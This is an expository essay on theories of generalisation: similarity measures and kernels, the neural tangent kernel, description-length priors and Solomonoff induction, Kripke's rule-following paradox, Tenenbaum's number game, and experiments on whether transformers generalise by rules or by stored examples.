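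Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for Similarity*, quote an earlier conclusion that two objects have no single degree of similarity, because the weight of each feature varies with context and task. For much the same reason, Nelson Goodman thought similarity was useless as an explanation. Medin and colleagues are more hopeful because they think the process of comparing two things determines in a systematic way which respects matter. If so, a similarity account could still hold despite Tversky's findings, but it would have to predict the feature weights in each context before it could predict how learners generalise.

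### Predicting with a kernel

Prediction algorithms use similarity too. A *kernel* is a similarity measure that an algorithm uses to weigh its training examples when it predicts a new case. Suppose positions 1 to 4 carry the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the kernel is exp(−distance), which is Shepard's curve applied to positions in the series. To predict the number at position 5, the algorithm gives the examples these weights:

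| Position | Number | Distance from 5 | exp(−distance) | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.018 | 3% |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 0.050 | 9% |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 0.135 | 24% |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 0.368 | 64% |

The weighted average is about 6.99. Different positive weights would give a different answer, but an average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so no such learner can predict more than 8. This learner also predicts 6.99 at position 6 and at position 100, because moving further along shrinks all four weights by the same factor and leaves their shares unchanged.

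The learner could instead compare the steps between successive numbers, rather than the numbers themselves. The three steps so far are all 2, so any weighted average of them is 2, and the learner adds 2 to 8 and predicts 10. It still averages with the same kernel, and only its representation has changed. With 1, 2, 4, 8, the same learner would average steps of 1, 2 and 4, and could not predict more than 12. To reach 16, it would have to compare ratios. If we choose the representation after deciding which continuation we want, similarity adds very little to the explanation.

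Many kernel methods predict with a sum rather than an average. The sum is c₁k(x, x₁) + … + cₙk(x, xₙ), where k is the kernel, and the method sets the coefficients c so that the sum matches every example. With the kernel exp(−distance), this method reproduces 2, 4, 6 and 8 exactly and then predicts 8/e, or about 2.94, because its predictions fall towards zero with distance from the examples. If the kernel is instead the product of the two positions, the method returns the line 2x and predicts 10. But the product is an odd measure of similarity, because it scores position 5 as less similar to itself (25) than to position 100 (500). Mathematicians call both functions kernels, but only exp(−distance) resembles what Quine and Shepard meant by similarity.

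People, unlike the averaging learner, readily predict values outside the range they have seen. *Unifying Principles of Generalization* (Wu, Meder and Schulz, 2024) traces this finding to experiments by J. Douglas Carroll in 1963. With enough practice, people can learn to fill the gaps between examples on almost any curve, but beyond the last example they strongly expect a straight line. A model based only on nearness explains the gap-filling but not the straight line. Wu and colleagues favour Gaussian process regression, a method that assigns probabilities to whole functions and uses a kernel to set how closely the values at two points should be related. It describes much of how people learn functions, but the modeller can choose from many kernels, including linear ones and ones for repeating patterns. Its success is evidence for similarity in Shepard's sense only where the kernel that fits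 people best declines with distance.

### When a neural network behaves as a kernel method

A neural network calculates its answers using many adjustable numbers called weights. Gradient descent trains the network by repeatedly shifting each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error on the examples. A shift made for one example also changes the network's answers to other inputs.

Let f(x) be the network's answer to x, and let the gradient ∇f(x) list how fast that answer changes as each weight increases. If the answer to an example x′ falls short of its target by e, a small training step of size η changes the weights by ηe∇f(x′). The answer to x then changes by about

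ηe K(x, x′), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′).

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced and named K in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). K measures how far a correction to one answer carries over to another, which is close to what Shepard measured in pigeons.

K depends on the weights, so in general it changes during training. But Jacot and colleagues proved that, for networks whose random starting weights are scaled in a certain way, K stays constant in the limit of infinitely wide layers. In a very wide network, so many weights contribute to the output that each one barely changes. Once trained to fit its examples, the network makes the same predictions as the kernel method with fitted coefficients, apart from a contribution from its random starting answers. This supports the similarity account, because we can calculate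 K from the network's design and know how the network will extend its examples to new inputs before training begins.

In ordinary networks the weights move enough to change K, and a tiny network is enough to show how. Let the input have two features, x₁ and x₂, each either 1 or −1, and let the network compute f(x) = a(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂). Its three weights are a, w₁ and w₂, and its kernel is

K(x, x′) = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)(w₁x₁′ + w₂x₂′) + a²(x₁x₁′ + x₂x₂′).

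If a starts at 1 and the other weights start at 0, K is 0 between (1, 1) and (1, −1), which share their first feature, and between (1, 1) and (−1, 1), which share their second. Correcting the answer for (1, 1) would therefore leave the other two answers unchanged, at least if the step is very small.

If we now train the network on all four possible inputs, in very small steps, to return the first feature and ignore the second, training ends with a² ≈ 1.62, w₁² ≈ 0.62 and w₂ = 0. K is now 0.62 between (1, 1) and (1, −1), and −0.62 between (1, 1) and (−1, 1). If we correct the answer for (1, 1) again, the answer for (1, −1) moves in the same direction and the answer for (−1, 1) moves in the opposite direction. Training has made inputs similar, as measured by K, when they share the feature that determines the correct answer.

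Researchers call this feature learning, and the kernel calculated at the start doesn't capture it. In *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019), Arora and colleagues calculated the fixed kernel for an infinitely wide image network and tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The kernel labelled about 77% of the test pictures correctly, roughly 6 percentage points less than an ordinary finite network of the same design. So the starting kernel accounts for much of the network's accuracy on this task, but not all of it.

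### Which training examples drive a prediction

We can track K even when it changes during training. At each step, every example x′ in use changes the network's answer to x by about ηeK(x, x′), where e and K take their values at that step. Adding up these changes over training shows how much each example contributed to the final answer. But the similarity in this sum is partly a product of the training, so the sum can describe how the network generalised only afterwards and can't predict it.

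For a large language model, keeping such a record would take a great deal of computation. Researchers instead use influence functions, which estimate how an answer would change if one training document counted slightly more. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues applied them to two language models and a sample of five million training documents in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025). When a question asked for a fact, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and they differed from one question to the next. For simple mathematical problems, the most influential documents rarely contained the answer. Documents that influenced one problem tended to influence others of the same type, even with different numbers, and many of them showed how to do the calculation in words or computer code.

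A defender of similarity can say that these documents resemble the problem in the procedure they use. But recognising that resemblance requires knowing which procedure solves the problem, and two texts that share a procedure may have hardly any words in common. An account based on stored examples fits the factual questions much better.

### Human and network similarity compared

Networks and people may generalise in similar ways if they treat the same things as similar. *Evaluating (and Improving) the Correspondence Between Deep Neural Networks and Human Representations* (Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths, 2018) compared the two using people's similarity ratings for photographs, including the ratings that Marjieh and colleagues later analysed. *Deep Vision Models Follow Shepard's Universal Law of Generalization* (Carstensen, Favila and Frankland, 2025) used the same data, with 24 image networks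 and six sets of 120 pictures. The study took the list of numbers each picture produced in a network's last layer before the output, and measured the distance between two pictures by the angle between their lists.

The networks differed in design. Some had learned to sort pictures into a thousand classes, some had learned to match pictures with captions, and some had trained on pictures without labels. For all these types of network, human similarity ratings fell steeply with network distance and then levelled off. A Gaussian curve, which is flat very close to zero, fitted the ratings best. When the researchers grouped pairs by distance and averaged within each group, the Gaussian accounted for 85% of the variation, Shepard's exponential for 82% and a straight line for 68%.

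This test avoids the circularity in earlier work because almost none of the networks had trained on human similarity judgments. The one type that had, DreamSim, did no better than the others. Network distances also accounted for about 87% of the variation in distances that the researchers derived from people's ratings, while a pixel-by-pixel comparison of the pictures accounted for 8%. Both the 85% and the 87% are for averages over many pairs, which remove most of the disagreement about particular pairs and make the match look closer than it is.

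The disagreement was systematic for pairs that people found very similar. Two photographs of giraffes, for example, may lie further apart in a network than people's ratings suggest. Carstensen and colleagues found this pattern in every network and every set of pictures they tested. On the similarity account, these pairs should matter most, since a learner relies most on the examples closest to the new case.

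## Simplicity as an ordering of hypotheses

Gilboa's *Philosophical Applications of Kolmogorov's Complexity Measure* traces back to at least Wittgenstein's *Tractatus* (1922) the idea that people choose the simplest theory that fits the evidence. Choosing this way requires a *simplicity ordering*, a ranking of hypotheses from simpler to more complex. People rank hypotheses in several ways, and a hypothesis can be simple in one ranking but complex in another.

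### Parameters, special clauses and length

Scientists who fit curves often count parameters, the numbers they must set before a hypothesis makes definite predictions. A line y = ax + b has two, and a parabola y = ax² + bx + c has three. Quine observed that a preference for few parameters affects what scientists count as success. If a line fits the early measurements and later ones show a slight bend, they add a parameter and say they have refined the hypothesis rather than refuted it. He found the same effect in rounding, where a prediction of 5.2 allows ten times as much deviation as one of 5.21 and so is ten times as likely to be confirmed, whether or not nature is simple.

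Another way to rank hypotheses is by the number of special clauses they need. Quaddition needs a clause for numbers of 57 and above, and addition needs none. Counting parameters would not distinguish these two functions, because neither has any free parameters. A polynomial with sixteen coefficients has many parameters but no special clause.

A third way to rank hypotheses is by length. Harman (1988), in *The Simplest Hypothesis*, considers data in which 1 goes to 2, 3 to 6, 4 to 8 and 9 to 18. The formula F(X) = 2X fits these data using 7 symbols, and F(X) = 2X + (X−1)(X−3)(X−4)(X−9) fits them using 28. But anyone can introduce a single symbol for the long formula, so the count means little until we settle which symbols to allow.

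Harman suggests measuring simplicity by the number of steps a person needs to get from the hypothesis to the data. For X = 7, doubling gives 14 in one step, while the long formula takes several steps to give −130, and no abbreviation shortens the calculation. On this measure, simplicity varies with skill, since someone who knows by heart that 4 × 7 is 28 needs fewer steps than someone who has to add up sevens.

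### Description length and the prior

Computer scientists settle the allowed symbols in advance by choosing a machine. The *description length* of a hypothesis is the number of bits, or binary digits, needed to state it in a given language, and here the language is the machine's programming language. Let U be a universal machine, meaning one that can imitate any other computer if it has the right program. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x relative to U is the length of the shortest program that makes U print x:

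K_U(x) = min{length of p : U(p) = x}.

A string of a million alternating 0s and 1s has low complexity, because a short program can print "01" half a million times. A string recording a million coin tosses almost always has high complexity. Fewer than one in a million strings of that length can be printed by a program more than 20 bits shorter than the string, because each program prints only one string and there are far fewer programs that short than there are strings.

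K_U depends on the machine U, since another machine may need a longer or shorter program for the same string. For any two universal machines, the invariance theorem limits this difference in length to a constant that is the same for every string. No algorithm can calculate K_U for every string. To confirm that a program is the shortest one that prints x, an algorithm would have to rule out every shorter program, and no general method can determine whether a program that is still running will ever print x.

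We can turn description lengths into a prior by tossing a fair coin for each bit of the program. A program of L bits then has probability 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the prior. We require that no complete program is the beginning of another, which ensures that the probabilities add up to no more than 1.

A small language is enough to compare "add 2" with the rule that Wittgenstein's pupil followed, simplified to "add 2 up to 1000, then 4". Two bits select whether to add, subtract, multiply or divide. A whole number n takes 2k + 1 bits, where 2ᵏ is the largest power of two that does not exceed n, so 2 takes 3 bits, 4 takes 5 and 1000 takes 19. One bit after each clause indicates whether another follows, and each further clause begins with the number at which it takes over.

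| Part of the rule | "Add 2" | "Add 2 up to 1000, then 4" |
|---|---|---|
| add | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| end, or another clause | 1 | 1 |
| from 1000 | – | 19 |
| add | – | 2 |
| 4 | – | 5 |
| end | – | 1 |
| Total bits | 6 | 33 |

The extra clause adds 27 bits, so the prior odds in favour of "add 2" are 2²⁷ to 1, or about 134 million to 1. The pupil's exercises up to 1000 fit both rules, so they don't change these odds, but the next number eliminates one of the rules.

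These odds overstate how confident the learner should be, because the pupil's rule is only one of many rivals. Others change at 1002 or 1500, or go on in steps of 3 or 40. Adding up the priors of all the rules that begin with "add 2" and bring in a second clause at 1000 or later gives odds of about 980 to 1 in favour of plain "add 2". If the learner had seen the series only up to 100, the odds would be about 89 to 1. More examples therefore help her by eliminating the rules that change early.

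All these figures depend on the language. A language with a one-bit word for the pupil's rule would favour 1004.

### Solomonoff's predictor

The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff used a prior of this kind in 1964 to design a predictor for any sequence. Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes the method for sequences of 0s and 1s. Each hypothesis gives the next bit a probability that may depend on all the bits so far. The predictor works in four steps.

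1. Give every hypothesis a positive starting weight, such as 2⁻ᴸ for a hypothesis of L bits, so that the weights add up to no more than 1.
2. Predict the next bit with the weighted average of the hypotheses' probabilities.
3. When the bit arrives, multiply each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to that bit.
4. Divide all the weights by their total, so that they add up to 1, and return to step 2.

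Suppose there are only three hypotheses, and the sequence begins 1, 0.

| | At the start | After 1 | After 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of "always 1" | 1/2 | 4/7 | 0 |
| Weight of "1 and 0 in turn" | 1/4 | 2/7 | 4/5 |
| Weight of "fair coin" | 1/4 | 1/7 | 1/5 |
| Predicted probability that the next bit is 1 | 7/8 | 9/14 | 9/10 |

The 0 eliminates "always 1", and the predictor now relies mostly on "1 and 0 in turn". The fair coin keeps some weight because it can produce any sequence.

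Sterkenburg measures a predictor's performance by log loss. A predictor that gave probability p to the bit that came next loses −log₂ p bits, which is 0 bits if p was 1, 1 bit if p was 1/2, and 2 bits if p was 1/4. On any sequence, the total loss of Solomonoff's predictor exceeds that of any hypothesis in the mixture by at most −log₂ w bits, where w is that hypothesis's starting weight.

The proof is short. Let μᵢ(x) be the probability that hypothesis i gives to the whole sequence x. The mixture gives x the probability

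w₁μ₁(x) + w₂μ₂(x) + …,

and since no term is negative, this sum is at least as large as wᵢμᵢ(x) on its own. Probabilities multiply along a sequence, so log losses add up, and the total loss on x is −log₂ of the probability given to x. Taking −log₂ of both sides, we get

loss of the mixture ≤ loss of hypothesis i + (−log₂ wᵢ).

If the sequence in the table alternates for ever, "1 and 0 in turn" has no loss. Its starting weight was 1/4, so the predictor's total loss can never exceed 2 bits. The predictor lost 1.68 bits on the first two predictions. The remaining losses can total at most 0.32 bits however long the sequence becomes, so they shrink towards zero and the predictor becomes nearly certain of each correct bit.

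With weights of 2⁻ᴸ, the limit −log₂ w is the description length, L. A predictor using the small language above would lose at most 33 bits on the series that Wittgenstein's pupil writes. Most of that loss would come at one step, when the predictor was almost sure of 1002 but 1004 appeared.

Solomonoff's mixture contains every computable hypothesis, so the same reasoning shows that it eventually predicts every computable sequence correctly. Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity explains this success. The proof requires every hypothesis to have positive weight, but it still holds if some long hypotheses start with more weight than some short ones. A preference for short programs determines which sequences the predictor learns with few errors. That is an advantage only if the sequences it is given tend to have short programs.

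### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that no formal method of induction that we could carry out would be universal in this way. His target was Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. In Sterkenburg's version, the argument shows that no computable predictor converges to the correct answers on every computable sequence.

Every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence. One such sequence has a 0 wherever the predictor gives 1 a probability above one half, and a 1 everywhere else. This sequence is computable because the predictor is computable and the rule is simple. The predictor never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half, so its log loss is at least 1 bit at every step and its predictions never converge to the correct ones.

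For example, after n bits, of which k were 1s, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) that the next bit is 1. This probability starts at 1/2, so we write 1. It rises to 2/3, so we write 0. It then returns to 1/2, so we write 1 again. Continuing this way produces the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, ..., a simple pattern that Laplace's rule never learns. Adding the alternating pattern to the rule would produce another computable predictor, which the same construction would defeat with a different sequence.

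Solomonoff's mixture of all computable hypotheses converges on every computable sequence, so it can't be computable. An algorithm that computed it would need a list of exactly those programs that always output a probability. No algorithm can produce this list, because it would have to identify in advance the programs that at some point run forever without outputting one.

Solomonoff also had another version, which Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov, made rigorous around 1970. It keeps programs that print a few bits and then get stuck, so the probabilities a program gives to a next 0 and a next 1 can add up to less than 1. An algorithm can list all these programs. It can also approximate the probability that their mixture gives to a sequence, by running more and more programs for longer and adding up what it finds. The estimate never falls, but nobody can tell how far it is below the true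 value.

A prediction is a ratio of two such probabilities, that of the sequence with the new bit and that of the sequence without it. As the estimates of both probabilities rise, their ratio can go up or down. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed in 2015 that the predictions can't always be approximated from below, even though the probabilities can. An algorithm can produce estimates that converge to the right prediction, but at any stage the latest estimate may be worse than the one before.

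So Solomonoff and Levin gave up proper probabilities and still did not get a predictor that anyone could run. A user has to stop the approximation to make a prediction. If she uses a computable rule to decide when to stop, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, and Putnam's construction gives a sequence on which it fails. Sterkenburg concludes that there is no universal prediction method. He adds that if universal accuracy is all we want, the plain mixture of computable hypotheses already achieves it with proper probabilities.

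Supporters often treat Solomonoff's predictor as an ideal for real learners to approximate. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that two of their replies to critics conflict. They say that the prior's dependence on an arbitrary choice of machine makes no difference in the long run, and that we can use computable approximations because nobody can compute the predictions themselves. But the computable approximations do not share the long-run behaviour of the original, so supporters can't give both replies. Sterkenburg also points out that any computable predictor counts as an approximation for some choice of universal machine. The advice to approximate the ideal therefore rules out no computable predictor until someone has defended a particular machine.

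### Kripke's objection to simplicity

Someone might answer Kripke's sceptic by counting the bits needed to state each hypothesis. On this view, the woman is much less likely to have meant quaddition than addition, because quaddition needs an extra clause. Kripke discusses the appeal to simplicity on pages 37 to 40 of his 1982 book and, according to Speaks (2008) in *Some more proposed solutions to the skeptical paradox*, rejects it as confused.

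*The paradox and the solution* (2020), a lecture handout on the book, explains his reason with his example of electrons. We can't observe electrons directly, so we accept the hypothesis that gives the simplest explanation of what we do observe. A higher being who could see electrons would have no use for simplicity. Simplicity helps us because we don't know a fact that exists whether or not we know it.

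The sceptic holds that even such a being would find no fact about what the woman meant. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* describes his demand as metaphysical for this reason, so better evidence would not meet it. Odds of 134 million to 1 are a reason to favour one hypothesis over another, but if there is no fact about what she meant, nothing could ever settle which is right.

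An instrumentalist, who regards theories as tools for prediction and does not ask whether they are true, can still prefer the addition hypothesis because it is handier. According to the handout, this brings him close to the sceptic's position, since both deny that the hypothesis describes a fact.

The appeal to simplicity also looks odd from the woman's own point of view. When she says that she means addition, she takes herself to know this directly. She has not compared two theories of herself and chosen the one with fewer clauses.

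### Whether a built-in preference is the missing fact

A defender of simplicity can instead reply that the woman herself prefers simpler rules, and that this is a fact about her, rather than claim that we should prefer the simpler hypothesis about her. Kripke's sceptic allows any fact as an answer, so he can't dismiss this one merely for being about her brain.

Suppose a machine tries the rules of the small language from shortest to longest and keeps the first one that fits its examples. After the series up to 1000, it has kept "add 2", so it writes 1002. A second machine works the same way, but the pupil's rule is shorter in its language, so it writes 1004. The two machines gave the same answers up to 1000, so those answers alone cannot explain the difference. It comes from the order in which each machine searches, which an engineer could have discovered before either reached 1000. This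 fully answers the question of selection, provided that we can find out the learner's language without first looking at how it continues the series.

The preference does not establish that the first machine is accurate, since a teacher who wanted steps of 4 after 1000 would have marked it wrong.

The question of content is harder, because the sceptic can treat the preference as he treated the woman's instructions to herself. Everything she has learned so far fits a preference for short rules, but also a preference for short rules in her first million problems and long ones afterwards. Kowalenko (2003) argues in *The Goodman-Kripke Paradox* that whenever we ascribe a disposition to someone, we fit a curve to what they have done. If we pick the first preference because it is the simpler description of her, we have assumed the standard of simplicity that was supposed to answer the sceptic.

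Opening up a machine to read its stored rule doesn't avoid this problem, because the rule is stored as a pattern of charges, which counts as "add 2" only because of how the rest of the machine uses it. If a worn part makes the machine write 1004 after 1000, we can call this a malfunction or a longer rule correctly followed, just as we could with Smith's failure to carry. Kripke raised this difficulty about machines in general, and pointed out that we normally settle it by asking what the designer intended. That doesn't help here, because the same question arises about the content of the designer's intention, and because nobody designed the woman.

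We could settle the matter by adding the principle that a learner follows the simplest rule that fits its workings well enough. On this principle, the machine with the worn part is following "add 2" and has made a mistake. Simplicity would then be part of what makes it true that the learner follows one rule rather than another, and not merely our evidence for it. But this principle is separate from the learner's own preference for short rules, and would apply equally to a learner without that preference.

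David Lewis defended a view of this kind, in a passage that Speaks reproduces. He agreed that someone could perversely read anything written in a person's brain as an instruction to quadd, but held that addition is still the default interpretation because quadding is "worse by a disjunction". A person can still intend to quadd, but she has to do something that fits addition badly, such as announcing that she will start quadding tomorrow. Lewis's ranking rests on his view that some ways of going on are objectively more alike than others, not on how many bits it takes to state each rule in some language. His answer to the sceptic therefore depends on similarity as much as on simplicity.

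## How similarity and simplicity are related

Within a single task, people sometimes answer as if they were comparing each new case with remembered ones and sometimes as if they were looking for the simplest rule, depending on which examples they see. In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, the psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum describes such a task and argues that one calculation explains both kinds of answer, although the two methods seem quite different.

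### The number game

Tenenbaum asked eight people to imagine a computer program that accepts some whole numbers up to 100 and rejects the rest. The program follows a simple concept, such as "x is odd" or "x is between 30 and 45". He showed them one or four numbers that the program accepts, supposedly picked at random, and asked how likely the program was to accept each of 30 other numbers.

After seeing only 16, people gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, with slightly higher ones for numbers that resembled 16 in some way. They rated 8 above 9 and 6, and 17 above 87. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated the other powers of two near 1 and everything else near 0, although all four examples are also even numbers. After seeing 16, 23, 19 and 20, which fit no simple arithmetical rule, they gave ratings that fell gradually with distance from the examples, dropping below one half about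 2 or 3 places beyond the smallest and largest.

### One calculation for both patterns

Tenenbaum's model contains 5,083 hypotheses, each a set of numbers. Some are mathematical, such as the even numbers, the squares and the powers of two. The rest are all the intervals of consecutive numbers. Each group gets half the prior probability.

For each example, the model multiplies a hypothesis's probability by the chance of picking that example at random from the hypothesis's set. This chance is 1 divided by the size of the set, or 0 if the set doesn't contain the example. For instance, a program picking at random from 50 even numbers has a 1 in 50 chance of picking 16. Tenenbaum calls the resulting preference for small sets the *size principle*. The probability that a new number belongs to the concept is the total probability of the hypotheses that contain it.

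There are 50 even numbers up to 100 and six powers of two from 2 to 64. The example 16 therefore favours the powers of two by 50/6, or about 8 to 1, and four such examples favour them by (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800 to 1. If 1 also counts as a power of two, the odds are about 7 to 1 and 2,600 to 1.

To see how the ratings change, suppose the learner considers only five hypotheses and gives them equal priors: the powers of two (6 numbers), the squares (10), the multiples of 4 (25), the even numbers (50) and the numbers from 10 to 20 (11).

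| New number | Hypotheses that contain it | Probability after 16 | Probability after 16, 8, 2, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | powers of two, multiples of 4, even | 54% | 100% |
| 12 | multiples of 4, even, 10 to 20 | 36% | 0.02% |
| 9 | squares | 24% | 0 |
| 17 | 10 to 20 | 22% | 0 |
| 6 | even | 5% | 0.02% |
| 87 | none | 0 | 0 |

After one example, 16, all five hypotheses are still possible. A number scores higher the greater the total probability of the hypotheses that contain it, so the learner's answers look like graded judgements of similarity to 16. After four examples, one hypothesis has nearly all the probability, and the learner appears to follow a rule.

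Many hypotheses still fit the four examples 16, 23, 19 and 20. The smallest interval that contains them is 16 to 23, with 8 numbers, but 15 to 24 has only 10. The examples are just (10/8)⁴, or about 2.4, times as probable under the smaller interval. Averaging over many such intervals makes generalisation fall off gradually at each end.

The full model accounted for 91% of the variation in people's ratings. Without the size principle, it accounted for 74%. When it used only the smallest hypothesis that fits, instead of averaging, it accounted for 47%. In a second experiment, people learned invented names for objects in photographs, and the three versions accounted for 98%, 83% and 76%, respectively.

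Later work with far more data supports averaging more clearly than the size principle. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) used people's answers to 255 sets of examples and scored each version of the model by how far its predictions diverged from those answers, with 0 being a perfect match. The basic model scored 0.36. It did slightly better without the size principle, at 0.33, and much worse when it relied on the single most probable hypothesis instead of averaging over hypotheses, at 0.60. *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues, 2025) drew on the same collection and found that people's answers fit the smallest available hypothesis better as the number of examples increases. Some of that narrowing would happen without the size principle, because extra examples also eliminate hypotheses.

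### Small sets and simple rules

The size principle favours smaller concepts, which are not always simpler. Given the examples 2, 8, 16 and 64, it favours "powers of two except 4 and 32", which contains only those four numbers, over "powers of two" by (6/4)⁴, or about 5 to 1. A learner with no other preference would never generalise, because it would always conclude that the concept contains only the examples.

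Tenenbaum avoids this by leaving such sets out of the model. A prior based on description length would also work. If stating the exception takes three more bits, the prior odds against it are 8 to 1, which outweigh the odds of 5 to 1 in its favour. But if twenty random examples included neither 4 nor 32, the size principle would favour the exception by about 3,300 to 1, and a sensible learner would begin to suspect that the program leaves them out.

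In *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026) build a preference for simplicity into their model of human learning. A language model proposes the hypotheses. Each has an English description and a short computer program that tests it against the examples. The prior favours hypotheses with short descriptions.

### Deriving similarity from something else

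Shepard derived his law by treating the class of relevant stimuli as a region of psychological space whose size and position the learner doesn't know. Suppose the space has one dimension and the region is an interval of length s that contains the example. If all possible positions of the interval are equally likely, the probability that it also contains a point at distance d from the example is 1 − d/s, or 0 if d is greater than s. An interval of length 10, for instance, has a 60% chance of containing a point 4 units away.

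The learner has to average over the possible lengths. In the number game, Tenenbaum gave each interval a prior proportional to s·e^(−s/σ), where σ sets the typical length. The size principle divides this by s, but the range of positions in which an interval contains the example is proportional to s, so the two cancel. On a continuous line, the average is

g(d) = ∫_d^∞ (1 − d/s) s e^(−s/σ) ds / ∫_0^∞ s e^(−s/σ) ds = e^(−d/σ),

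which is Shepard's exponential curve. The exact shape depends on the prior. If the learner knew that every region had length 10, the curve would be the straight line 1 − d/10.

In 2001, Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths extended this derivation to several examples and to hypotheses that aren't regions of a space. Wu and colleagues point out that the extended model is also equivalent to a special case of Tversky's comparison of features. Each hypothesis, such as being a power of two, acts as a feature, and two numbers are similar to the extent that they share features with high weights.

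Chater and Vitányi (2003), in *Simplicity*, derive similarity from description length. They propose that two things are similar if a short program can turn a representation of one into a representation of the other. Adding 1 to each number turns the row 2, 4, 6, 8 into 3, 5, 7, 9, but turning it into 3, 9, 4, 7 takes a longer program, perhaps one that lists the new numbers. They report that Shepard's law follows with few further assumptions. The coin-tossing prior, which gives a program of L bits a probability of 2⁻ᴸ, roughly explains why. If the chance of confusing two things depends on the chance of producing the program that connects them, the chance of confusion falls exponentially as the program gets longer.

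This measure need not be symmetric. Deleting detail usually takes a shorter program than adding it, because a program that adds detail has to specify what to add. The measure could fit the asymmetry Tversky found in judgments of North Korea and China, provided that judging A's similarity to B means turning B into A. But the number of bits depends on how the mind represents the two things, and Chater and Vitányi acknowledge that psychologists disagree about how it does so.

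### Different ways to reach the same answers

If one calculation gives both patterns, asking whether a learner uses rules or similarity may seem pointless. Hahn and Chater discuss a rule of thumb for classifying imaginary animals, in which an animal is a "builder" if it has at least two of three features: long legs, an angular body and spots. A learner who compares each animal with a typical builder, and requires at least two of these features to match, will give the same answers.

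Hahn and Chater distinguish rules from similarity by how a learner uses its knowledge. Applying a rule means checking that a case strictly meets an abstract condition, while using similarity means partly matching the case to a detailed record. The same knowledge can be used either way. Someone who knows that monkeys like bananas can apply this as a rule to a particular monkey, or use monkeys as a similar case when guessing whether gorillas like bananas.

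By this test, every hypothesis in Tenenbaum's model is a rule, since a number either belongs to the set or doesn't. The gradual slopes come from uncertainty about which rule is right. A learner who stored examples and compared them directly could produce the same slopes. Tenenbaum accepts this possibility, noting that brain-imaging studies have separated the processing of rules from the processing of examples. He suggests that the brain might approximate his calculation with two simpler processes.

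The effect of example order gives some evidence about how people generalise. Order affects people's answers but can't affect those of Tenenbaum's model, which multiplies the same factors whatever the order. Given 30, 31, 33, 24, 21, 36, 39, people tend to soon settle on numbers near 30 and stay with them, even though most of the later examples suggest multiples of 3. If 31 comes near the end, they settle on multiples of 3 and disregard it. Piriyakulkij and colleagues reproduced this by limiting their model to 70 hypotheses at a time, which it revised as examples arrived. Cutting the number to 20 also reproduced the stronger effect of early examples on people who had to memorise other numbers during the task. People probably carry a few hypotheses forward rather than average over thousands.

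### Rules and examples in transformers

Researchers have adapted experiments from psychology to test whether neural networks generalise by simple rules or by similarity. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2021) describes a learner who sees a green diamond called a "dax", and a purple circle and a purple diamond both called "feps". The learner must then name a green circle. Colour alone explains the labels, so a learner who looks for the simplest rule says "dax", as people typically do. A learner who relies on overall similarity is undecided, because the green circle shares its colour with the dax and its shape with one of the feps. In a simple version of this test, neural networks fell between a purely rule-based method and a purely similarity-based one, and larger networks relied more on similarity.

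Transformers, the networks behind most language models, can learn from examples during training, which changes their weights, or from examples in a prompt, which doesn't. In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) gave small transformers the same kind of test both ways. The networks always followed the rule when the examples came in training. When the examples came in the prompt, they chose the two labels equally often, as similarity predicts. A language model with 70 billion weights partly followed the rule even with examples in the prompt, while one with a billion weights relied almost entirely on similarity. Training a small transformer on problems that required a rule made it follow rules in its prompts too, so the preference depends on the training data as well as the network's design. In *Case-Based or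 Rule-Based*, a 2024 study of arithmetic in transformers, language models fine-tuned on written-out rules for adding numbers of up to five digits could then add numbers of up to twelve.

A newer experiment uses a rule for which similarity between inputs gives the wrong answer. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) trained small transformers on rows of 0s and 1s. Each cell's next value is 1 if an odd number of 1s appear among the cell and its two neighbours, and 0 otherwise. Gray withheld the answer for one of the eight possible three-cell patterns, for example 111, whose correct answer is 1.

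The three patterns that differ from 111 in one cell have the answer 0, the three that differ in two cells have the answer 1, and 000 has the answer 0. If the patterns vote and nearer ones count at least as much as more distant ones, the first three outweigh or tie with the second three. 000 adds another vote for 0, so the result is 0, which is the wrong answer for 111.

Only 8 of 80 transformer training runs got the missing value for 111 right within 50 passes through the data, but longer training on patterns that had failed at first succeeded in 47 of 60. The data contained indirect evidence of the value, because a wrong value for 111 led to errors in later rows, where the network received corrections. Two steps of the process are enough to work out the missing value. The experiment therefore shows that a transformer can recover a rule that similarity between inputs would miss, but not that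 it prefers simple rules when the evidence leaves the choice open. Similarity did work when applied to the internal states of the successful networks. A nearest-neighbour method that compared the final states for a cell and its neighbours, instead of the raw patterns, was right 72% to 100% of the time.

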